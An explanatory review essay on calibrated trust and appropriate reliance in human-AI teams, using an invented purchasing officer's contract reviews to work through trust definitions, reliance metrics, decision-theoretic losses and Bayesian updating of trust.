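# Calibrated trust in human–AI teams, at work and in private life

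## What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how much an AI system deserves it. A person whose trust is calibrated tends to follow the system where it performs well and serves her interests, and to check or overrule it elsewhere. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea long before chatbots, for autopilots, plant controllers and the computer decision aids of the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports a steep rise in interest between 2012 and 2022, but no agreed definition and much confusion between appropriate trust and appropriate reliance.

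In an invented example, Ruth buys parts for a manufacturing firm. One morning she gives an AI assistant a supplier's contract and asks what is missing. The assistant correctly points out that nothing in the contract caps her firm's liability, and she asks the supplier for a cap. At home that evening, still signed in to the account her employer provides and administers, she asks the same assistant why two of her fingers have been numb for a week. It answers that she probably has a compressed nerve and should rest her wrist. This advice sounds as confident as the advice about the contract. Ruth can't tell from its tone whether the assistant is as good at symptoms as at contracts, or whose interests it serves when she asks about her health on her employer's account.

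### Trust, reliance and the match between them and the machine

The usual starting point is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated machinery. It defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, still opens its trust chapter with this definition. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter. If Ruth could check every clause herself in a minute, she would have little need to trust anything, and if the contract were a classroom exercise, she would have nothing to lose.

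Trust, on this definition, is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, such as following the AI, using it or handing it a task. Lee and See borrow a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, Ruth believes the assistant caught the last three omissions, so she comes to trust it and means to use it on the next contract, but then the deadline moves up and she signs without opening it. Workload, self-confidence and the effort involved all affect whether trust leads to reliance. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, giving people information about an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice) brought their confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take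 its advice. Conversely, if her boss wants every contract to go through the assistant, Ruth may rely on it even though she distrusts it.

Lee and See picture calibration as a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Lee and See add two finer properties, and made-up numbers help show why a person whose trust matches capability on average can still go wrong.

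Suppose the assistant correctly spots missing clauses in 95 contracts out of 100, but correctly judges whether a penalty clause would stand up in court only 55 times out of 100. Ruth has one overall opinion of the assistant and expects it to be right about 75 times out of 100 on either job. If the two jobs come up equally often, her expectation is right on average, but it is 20 points too high for penalty clauses and 20 too low for missing clauses. Her trust lacks *functional specificity*, which means attaching to a particular function of the system. Trust can also be specific to time. With high temporal specificity, Ruth's trust would fall when she feeds in a badly scanned document, and she would reassess it after the vendor replaces the underlying model. With low temporal specificity, it would follow only the assistant's long-run record.

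*Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Say Ruth does form two opinions, and now expects 80 on missing clauses and 70 on penalties. Her trust has become specific, but it differs by only 10 points where capability differs by 40, which Lee and See would call poor resolution. She will still check the penalty clauses too little.

It is harder to say how sharply people distinguish one domain from another. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, noted that earlier studies had not compared domains within the same study. We would want such a comparison before saying anything about Ruth's contract and her fingers.

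### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for the results of bad calibration come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring the machine or to let its output bias their decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms.

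Misuse and disuse describe a person's overall way of working with a machine. For a single piece of advice, the matching terms are over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output).

Abuse, the least quoted of the four terms, is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how that affects the people who remain in it. Parasuraman and Riley note that it can lead to both misuse and disuse. If Ruth's firm bought the assistant and halved the time allowed for each contract in the same week, her failure to check penalty clauses would have begun with her managers' decisions.

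Good calibration does not guarantee good results, either. The National Academies point to conflicting findings on whether calibrated trust improves joint performance. They cite one reason why it might not, which is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. If Ruth and the assistant overlook the same clauses, she can know exactly how accurate it is and still sign a bad contract.

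### Why ability is not enough

One axis of Lee and See's graph is labeled both capability and trustworthiness, as if they were the same thing. This does little harm when the graph is applied to an autopilot, which serves only its user. But when a vendor sells an assistant, an employer configures it and an employee talks to it, its trustworthiness depends on whose interests it serves as well as on its abilities and limits.

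*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust between people to three. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a specific domain, so a gifted analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A firm that consistently followed the principle of profit at all costs would still lack integrity to anyone who rejects that principle.

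Mayer and colleagues hold that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. In their example, an employee is looking for a mentor, and one candidate is a manager who knows the business thoroughly and is known for honesty. They suggest that the employee might still not tell this manager about her mistakes, because a manager with no particular attachment to her might use what she confides "in a way that helps the company most", possibly at her expense.

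The assistant could be in the manager's place. If Ruth's numbness comes from her work, her employer has a stake in what she learns about it. A capable assistant could give her entirely correct advice about wrists and never mention that she might report a work injury. No test of accuracy would catch that omission. The example shows only that an assistant can be accurate without being on Ruth's side, and that she has checked only its accuracy. It isn't evidence that any product behaves this way.

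The 1995 paper sets out theoretical propositions for others to test. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999), a 14-month field study of trust in human managers, provided some support. It found that employees trusted top management more after the introduction of an appraisal system they considered more acceptable, and that perceived ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link.

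The scheme may not carry over to software, because Mayer and colleagues confine their definition to a party that seems to act with a will of its own towards the person who trusts it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, went further and called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy; *Keep Trusting* sets out his objection and the debate around it. Lee and See adapt the scheme to automation by replacing ability with *performance* (what the automation does), integrity with *process* (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and benevolence with *purpose* (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended).

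The translation is partly a concession to Metzinger. A program that sorts clauses need not wish Ruth well, and it may well be confused to ask whether it does. But somebody decided what the program was for, and we can still ask whether the people and companies behind it are benevolent, since they can certainly act for or against her.

People seem to consider an adviser's reasons as well as its answer when choosing whom to consult. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 adults in the US and UK to complete a values questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbot advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, but justified it with a value the participant ranked lower. Another reasoned from the participant's preferred value but recommended the opposite option. The third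 matched on both. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often (40% of choices) chose the one that shared their reasons but disagreed with their decision.

That preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and many then wanted no adviser. For a consultation, 12% opted out, compared with 38% for letting the AI act on their behalf. This fits Lee and See's definition, which includes vulnerability, because people have more to lose when they let an adviser act for them than when they only listen to it. However, the tasks were hypothetical and the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study is evidence of what people want from an adviser but cannot show whether their trust was calibrated.

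### The system, its maker and the organisation that deploys it

"I trust the AI" leaves unclear who or what is being trusted. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) separate the assistant from the company that develops it, and ask whether each is competent and whether its aims align with the user's. At work, trust also involves the organisation that deploys the assistant. Ruth's employer chose the product, administers the account and sets the rules for its use.

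The companion app Replika shows why users need to judge an app's maker separately from the app. In early 2023 its developer, Luka, discontinued features that some users had come to depend on emotionally. A user could have known exactly what the companion could do and still have been wrong about Luka. Manzini and colleagues describe an asymmetry of power here, in which a developer can make decisions that affect its users' lives with little risk of comparable harm to itself, while private companies often owe their duties mainly to their shareholders.

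Trust in the deploying organisation is also distinct from trust in the people who run it day to day. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and just it seemed. Ruth may think very highly of her boss but have no clear view of the firm's IT policy.

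She might have compared forty of the assistant's contract reviews with those of the firm's lawyer and learned its strengths and blind spots on contracts, but have no such record for its advice on symptoms. She might also assume, without having read the vendor's terms, that a conversation in her own kitchen is private. If her employer can read it, she has overtrusted her employer, even though she is right about how far to trust the assistant on contracts.

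A colleague might make the opposite mistake. He believes the firm reads every word, so he avoids the assistant, even for contracts, though the firm collects only a monthly count of log-ins. This is disuse of a good tool by someone who has misjudged his employer, but to others it looks like distrust of AI. Researchers who asked him only whether he trusts "the AI" would misclassify it.

The evidence a person needs differs as well. Ruth can test the assistant by checking its answers, but she can't learn from correct contract reviews how long the vendor keeps her questions or who at work can open them. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a stand-alone paper from the same research group, therefore calls for evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the practices of organisations, and governance by third parties. One employee could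 not gather most of this evidence on her own.

### Judge, see the advice, decide

Most laboratory studies of reliance use some version of what psychologists call the judge–advisor set-up. The participant, as judge, looks at a case and answers alone, sometimes with a confidence rating. The participant then sees the AI's advice and either keeps or changes the answer before moving on to the next case. The experimenter knows the correct answers and usually controls how often the advice is right.

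Experimenters ask for an initial answer because, without it, they couldn't tell whether a person who ends up agreeing with the AI was influenced by its advice or had thought the same all along. The informative cases are those where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's. If Ruth had correctly judged a clause to be harmless, then changed her mind because the assistant wrongly flagged it, the experimenter would record over-reliance. If she had wrongly passed a clause and stuck to her view despite a correct warning, the experimenter would record under-reliance. Researchers have several formulas for turning counts of these cases into scores.

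The procedure has drawbacks. People at work or at home seldom write down their own answer before they ask for advice, and doing so may make them think harder or cling to their first view. Some experiments therefore show the advice from the start, but they then can't directly compare a person's answers before and after seeing it. The procedure also measures reliance, not trust, so researchers studying trust have to add a questionnaire.

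A bigger limitation is that the adviser in these experiments normally has no vendor with something to sell and no employer with a stake in the answer. The National Academies observe that most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal, and they think that assumption needs examining. Results from this design are therefore mainly about the adviser's ability, on tasks where somebody already knows the right answer. The firm's lawyer comes close to knowing it for Ruth's contract, but it may be weeks before anyone knows the answer about her fingers.

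## Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Researchers usually measure people's trust in an AI system by asking them about it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Afterwards, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI", and the average was about 4.4. None of the statements refers to a particular review, so the ratings don't show whether a participant followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong.

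It is also hard to say what rating the AI deserved. It was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Participants knew neither figure. A rating of 4.4 could be too low for the AI's general accuracy and too high for its accuracy on those 16 reviews, and there is no obvious rule for converting rating points into percentages of correct advice.

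The ratings were weakly related to behaviour. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer when they had been wrong and it was right, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when its advice was wrong. This suggests that people who trust the AI more follow it more in general, which helps or harms depending on how often the AI is right.

Asking people how much they rely on the AI gives a closer, but still rough, measure of their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with the AI's advice (a correlation of 0.425). Someone who often agrees with the AI may also be doing so when its advice is wrong.

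### Using a source one doesn't trust

People can even rely more on a source they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of answers to electrical engineering questions, one from a person and one from an AI, first without labels and later with both true and swapped labels. They said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors, who had taught the material and knew where students struggle, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy and used it anyway. One student liked being able to check things "privately without anyone judging me" and admitted to using AI more than was probably wise. Another thought it was terrible at maths but had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

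Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, with trust depending on perceived competence while reliance depends on convenience and embarrassment. Eight interviews can show that one sometimes varies without the other, but not how often. The researchers also asked students what they did instead of observing them at work. The correlations above suggest that trust and reliance are connected, though less closely than is usually assumed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

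Part of the gap in the student study may come from a narrow idea of trust. Like the employee in Mayer and colleagues' mentor example, a student may trust a teaching assistant's knowledge of circuits but not trust him enough to show him what she doesn't understand. Pal and colleagues define trust as including a willingness to be vulnerable, and by that definition these students did not fully trust the teaching staff.

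The students still relied on a source they doubted, but that needn't be a mistake. A student who doubts an answer and checks it may be relying on the AI appropriately. To find out, a researcher would need the correct answers and a record of what the student did with each piece of advice.

### One hundred clauses

Suppose Ruth goes through 100 contract clauses and decides whether each one needs changing. She answers both before and after seeing the assistant's advice, as in the judge–advisor set-up, and the firm's lawyer later supplies the correct answers. Ruth's first answers and the assistant's advice are both right on 60 clauses and both wrong on 10. Only Ruth is right on another 10, and only the assistant is right on the remaining 20. Alone, Ruth would get 70 right and the assistant 80.

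Because each clause has only two possible answers, they disagree on exactly 30 clauses. Of the 20 where the assistant is right, Ruth switches on 12 and keeps her wrong answer on 8. Of the 10 where she is right, she keeps her answer on 6 and switches to the wrong one on 4. If she also keeps her answer whenever the assistant agrees with her, she gets 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 right.

Whether this is appropriate reliance depends on which clauses count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviews 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. It identifies three competing views of appropriate reliance, which it calls Traditional (10 studies), Appropriateness (10) and Dominance (2). Ruth's clauses are assessed differently under each view.

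| Clauses | Ruth at first | Assistant | Ruth finally | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial |
| 12 | wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial |
| 8 | wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial |
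| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental |

On the Traditional view, success means ending up with the AI's answer when it is right and a different answer when it is wrong, regardless of the person's first answer. By this measure, Ruth has 78 successes, 14 cases of over-reliance and 8 of under-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues object that this confuses good judgement with coincidence. In 60 of her 78 successes, the assistant only gave the same answer she already had. On the 10 clauses that she and the assistant both got wrong, she is counted as over-relying on advice that changed nothing.

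Their alternative, the Appropriateness view, counts only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. The person succeeds by switching to correct advice or by keeping a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Ruth has 18 successes and 12 failures, and the other 70 clauses are not counted.

On the Dominance view, reliance succeeds when the AI influences the person for the better. The view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which calls harmful influence automation bias and helpful influence algorithm appreciation, and applies its measures to four medical case studies. Ruth's totals are the same as on the Traditional view, with 78 good outcomes and 22 bad ones, but someone taking the Dominance view would look first at the 12 answers that the assistant improved and the 4 that it made worse. *Under what influence* (Cabitza, 2026) later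 found that AI influenced decisions about X-rays most, while people reading MRI scans relied heavily on their own first judgement. Scores for simple agreement with the AI did not show these differences.

Over-reliance has more than one definition, so two studies could report very different rates of it for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis label Ruth's 12 good switches "beneficial over-reliance" on the Dominance view, where over-reliance seems to mean giving up one's own answer for the AI's, whether or not the AI is right. Their appendix gives another definition, the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones, divided by all initial disagreements. That makes Ruth's over-reliance 4 out of 30, or 13%, compared with 14 out of 100 in the table.

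The choice of view can also affect what a study seems to have found. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their score on the Traditional view. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no evidence that participants got better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

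The studies have further limits. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), and seven used a simulated AI. Their tasks ranged from loan approvals to identifying birds, which makes their mixed results on interventions harder to compare. The review also found that researchers measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance, and seldom followed how reliance develops over repeated use.

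### Two ratios, and why the better judge can score lower

Schemmer and colleagues turn the Appropriateness view into two ratios:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right in which the person switches. For Ruth, this is 12/20 = 0.6.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong in which the person holds firm. For Ruth, this is 6/10 = 0.6.

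A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this in practice, partly because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

If Ruth's colleague Omar starts with the same 100 answers as she does but always adopts the assistant's, he scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. He gets 80 clauses right, two more than Ruth.

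Omar scores higher even though Ruth is better at *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. When she and the assistant disagree, she switches to its answer on 60% of the clauses where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong, while Omar switches on all of them. If Ruth had picked the 16 clauses she switched on at random, she would have finished with about 75 right on average, so her judgement gained her nearly three clauses. Omar still does better because the assistant is right twice as often as Ruth when they disagree, and she switches only about half the time.

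Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for when a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. The cases that the person rescues from wrong advice must outnumber the cases where the person throws away correct advice:

relative self-reliance × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (cases where only the AI was right)

For Ruth, the left side is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the right side is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Her 78 is the assistant's 80, plus the 6 she got right by holding firm, minus the 8 she got wrong by not switching. To beat the assistant while still switching on 12 of the 20, she would have to hold firm on at least 9 of the 10.

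Schemmer and colleagues call reliance over a whole set of tasks appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Neither Ruth nor Omar meets that standard, and neither did the participants in the hotel-review experiment. Those who saw advice without explanations kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they should have, but switched to the AI's in only 30% of the cases where they should have. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

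If all that matters is the number of correct clauses in this batch, Omar has the better policy. But he can never do better than the assistant, and if an update left it right on only 60 clauses, he would get only 60 right. To beat the assistant, a person has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and Ruth can't yet do this well enough. A study would have to report both accuracy and discrimination to show that she has some of this ability but would still get more clauses right by copying Omar.

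*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses a single number, the rate at which people follow correct advice divided by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Anything above 1 means people follow correct advice more readily. Ruth gets 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and Omar gets 1. But a very cautious colleague who switched to the assistant's answer on only 3 of the 20 clauses where it was right, and on 1 of the 10 where it was wrong, would also get 1.5. She would finish with 72 clauses right, having made very little use of a good adviser.

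Keeping the two ratios separate also makes it easier to see when people have become more willing to follow the AI without getting better at judging its advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment with 126 participants, the reverse held for explanations shown with confidence scores.

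Accuracy alone can hide even more about how well people choose which advice to follow. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person who follows seven of the ten. Depending on which seven, the person could make anywhere from four to ten correct decisions. They also reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right about 67% of the time and participants followed it about 86% to 88% of the time. Participants made correct decisions about 61% of the time, which is roughly what we would expect if they had accepted the AI's advice at random at the same rate.

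### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Ruth's shortfall could come from following the assistant too rarely or from following it on the wrong clauses. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by comparing a real person with an ideally rational one choosing between the same two recommendations.

Their *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Ruth does so in 12 + 4 = 16 of the 30, or 53%. They then calculate three reference scores, which for these 100 clauses are:

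- The *baseline* is the best score available from always following the same source. Here that source is the assistant, with 80.
- The *benchmark* is the score of someone who picks the better recommendation every time. If the clauses could be told apart perfectly, this would be 60 + 20 + 10 = 90. The 10 clauses that both got wrong are lost, because neither recommendation is correct.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score at Ruth's own rate of following. Someone who followed the assistant on 16 disagreements and chose them perfectly would take all 16 from the 20 where it was right, and would keep her own correct answers on the other 10. That gives 60 + 16 + 10 = 86.

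Ruth's *reliance loss* is the gap between 90 and 86, the 4 clauses she loses by following the assistant at the wrong rate. Her *discrimination loss* is the gap between 86 and her actual 78, the 8 clauses she loses by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources, here 90 − 80 = 10, which gives 0.4 and 0.8. These add up to more than 1, so Ruth lost more than the whole possible benefit of working with the assistant and scored lower than the assistant alone.

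By this measure Ruth under-relies, because she follows the assistant on 16 of the 30 disagreements and the ideal person would follow it on 20. Yet under the Traditional view, she had 14 cases of over-reliance and only 8 of under-reliance. Guo and colleagues criticise the usual definition for this kind of contradiction. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems the person should use the AI more. Researchers then count the errors, find that most come from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that the person should use it less.

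A discrimination loss of zero can be misleading. Omar's is zero, though he doesn't discriminate between good and bad advice at all. Because he follows 100% of the advice, he has no choice left about which to follow, so his entire loss of 10 clauses counts as reliance loss.

The benchmark of 90 also relies on hindsight. A clause may contain no clue to whether Ruth or the assistant is right. The rational policy would then be to follow the assistant on all 30 disagreements, which would lower the benchmark to 80. Ruth's only mistake would be following the assistant too seldom. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the hindsight figure as an upper limit. To get a lower limit, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group.

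One advantage of their approach is that it can weight some errors more heavily than others. The two ratios count every error once, although missing a clause that exposes the firm to unlimited liability is far worse than querying a harmless one.

Guo and colleagues show what the method adds by reanalysing an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI's help. These teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's advice did not improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to accept too much of it. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed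 the main problem.

The method can also show that an experiment had little chance of succeeding. In another study of fake hotel reviews, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideally rational person would have gained almost nothing from the participants' answers.

### Decisions without an answer key

All of these scores depend on the lawyer's list of correct answers. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol argued in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust to decisions for which no such list is possible, and that this makes it harder for people and AI to work out together what the decision is about.

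In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a thunderstorm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual test, this is appropriate reliance on correct advice. But the test is little help in judging whether the hiker decided well. Waiting for the fog to lift or turning back might have been wiser, and the decision aid compared only the paths' lengths.

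Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the possible outcomes are known, and their probabilities are known or could be found out. In a *large-world* problem, some of the possibilities or consequences can't be known in advance. They hold that calibrating trust makes sense in small worlds, but that in large ones it assumes a correct answer that nobody has, a fixed set of options, and a user whose goals stay the same while she talks to the AI.

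Benk and Sokol also point out that following an AI is only one way of coping with uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit list others, such as adopting a rule or taking small steps. Benk and Sokol would like AI to help people choose among these strategies and work out their goals and options. They argue that these questions never come up if the AI only makes a recommendation and the person only accepts or rejects it.

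They argue, fairly, that better mathematics alone wouldn't solve the problem. The framework of Guo and colleagues, for example, works only once somebody has settled the options and the value of each outcome. The 100 clauses can show how well Ruth uses advice about clauses, but not whether her firm should commit to this supplier for ten years.

Raees and Papangelis found that existing measures of appropriate reliance come mostly from tasks with fixed correct answers, and that hardly anyone has worked out what should replace them for generative AI. Park and colleagues make the same point about personal and moral advice, which may have no single correct answer.

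The hiker example is weaker than it first appears, because Lee and See already held that trust should be specific to a function. The decision aid was trustworthy about distances, but the hiker relied on it for a safe route through a storm. A person with well-calibrated trust would have noticed the difference. The example is therefore a good objection to scoring reliance one recommendation at a time, but it does little to weaken the older and broader idea of calibrated trust.

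The word "hinders" in the title also goes further than the evidence. Benk and Sokol present no experiment, and they say that trust is still relevant. They give good reasons to think that researchers have neglected how people frame decisions, but they don't show that calibrating trust makes people worse at framing them. An experiment could test this by giving some participants practice in judging an AI's advice and others help in setting out their goals and options. Independent experts would then rate how well each group had understood a messy problem.

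Without an answer key, reliance can be judged by its results. For open-ended tasks, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose counting reliance on a language model as appropriate if the person achieved the desired outcome and as over-reliance if not. For some kinds of advice, they would wait days or weeks before checking. But by this standard, the hiker over-relied because he slipped, while another hiker who took the same path and kept his footing did not. Benk and Sokol would rather judge how well a decision represented the person's goals and whether the strategy suited the decision. They admit that people may find it absurd to call a choice successful when it ended in a head injury, and they offer no scale for measuring either criterion.

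Even when some of the answers are known, a conversation with a chatbot is harder to score than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot to redraft a clause, keeps half of its wording, drops a sentence she dislikes and asks two more questions. She doesn't accept or reject its advice at any single moment. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text survives in the final version, how its early suggestions shape what the person does later, and whether the person opens the sources it cites. They also suggest planting errors in its answers to see whether people catch them, though this works only for mistakes the researcher can recognise.

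## How trust forms and changes with experience

Ruth had an opinion of the assistant before it read any contracts for her. A colleague had praised it, the vendor promised accuracy on its website, and she tends to give new software a chance. Every contract since then has given her some reason to raise or lower that opinion. Her current opinion affects whether she uses it for the next contract, and so what she sees it do.

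Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 127 studies of trust in automated systems in 2015, divide the influences on trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, including the type of task, the risks, and the person's workload and mood. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knows about the particular system. Some of it forms before she first uses the system, based on its reputation and her experience with similar products, and the rest develops as she watches it work.

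The layers of trust change at different speeds. Ruth's disposition to trust will probably be much the same next year, but a new deadline can change her situational trust between two contracts on the same afternoon. Learned trust is the layer that can change with the assistant's own record, so calibration through use depends mainly on this layer.

People's general readiness to trust AI continues to influence their trust in a particular system after they have seen it work. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 UK adults to assess 15 AI predictions about whether a mark on the skin was melanoma. Participants first answered three questions about their general readiness to trust AI. After all 15 cases, those answers still helped to predict how much they trusted this system, while their knowledge of AI and of skin cancer did not. People who saw only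 confident predictions in the introduction did not differ detectably from people who saw only unconfident ones.

### Updating a belief

The *Beta–Binomial* model gives a standard for how far a run of good and bad answers ought to move someone's opinion. It treats each answer as right or wrong with the same unknown probability. The person's belief about that probability is a curve, called a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. These work like a tally of right and wrong answers, which starts with imaginary answers that stand for what she assumed beforehand. Her expected accuracy is a / (a + b), and each new answer adds 1 to one side of the tally:

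new expectation = (a + new right answers) / (a + b + all new answers)

Suppose Ruth starts out expecting 80% accuracy, as firmly as if she had already seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so a = 8 and b = 2. She checks the next 10 answers and finds 6 right and 4 wrong, which lowers her expectation to 14/20, or 70%. That is halfway between the 80% she assumed and the 60% she saw, because the two are weighted equally, at 10 answers each. If she had held her first belief as firmly as 100 past answers, her expectation would have fallen only to 86/110, or about 78%.

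Omar also starts at 80% and holds the belief just as firmly, but he updates at half the model's rate. He lowers his estimate by 5 points instead of the 10 the evidence warrants, which leaves him at 75%.

Omar's slowness to update may do him no harm. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will get 6 or fewer answers right out of 10 about one time in eight, so Ruth may have lowered her opinion because of bad luck. Her curve still has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points after the update, and 10 answers can't settle whether the assistant's accuracy is 70% or 80%. But if its accuracy is really 60%, Omar will take longer to find out. Engineers also use such models to estimate a user's trust from moment to moment, so that interfaces can adapt to it.

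### Why errors weigh so much

In the model, the order of the answers doesn't affect Ruth's final expectation if she sees them all. If the 4 wrong answers come first, her expectation drops to 8/14, or 57%. Suppose she gives up on any tool she expects to be right less than 60% of the time. She will then stop before she sees the 6 right answers. If the right answers come first, her expectation climbs to 88% before the errors bring it down to 70%, and she keeps using the assistant. So early errors can do lasting damage to trust even when the user weighs every answer fairly.

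Experiments find that early experience with an AI affects later trust in it. Gadiraju, Ghantasala and colleagues had 201 people look for housing with an AI adviser in three sessions over a week. Trust developed slowly from session to session, and first impressions strongly influenced it. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment in which an image classifier had the same overall accuracy for everyone, but some participants saw its errors early and others saw them late. Early errors did lasting damage to the trust of participants who knew the subject well. Novices tended to over-rely on the classifier because they didn't know enough to spot its mistakes.

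When researchers record trust after every trial, they find that a failure changes it more than a success does. The model predicts part of this difference. When Ruth's tally is 8 to 2, one more right answer raises her expectation by less than 2 percentage points, while a wrong one lowers it by 7, because she was expecting right answers. Recovery is slow for the same reason. From 70%, she would need 10 right answers in a row to get back to 80%. If she counted every error twice, the first 10 answers would have taken her down to 58%, and she would then need 26 in a row. To show that people are being unreasonable, a researcher would therefore have to show that they lose trust faster than the model predicts, not just faster than they regain it.

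People also differ in how they update their trust. Researchers who track trust from trial to trial have sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust roughly follows a model like this one, "disbelievers", whose trust stays low, and "oscillators", whose trust swings widely.

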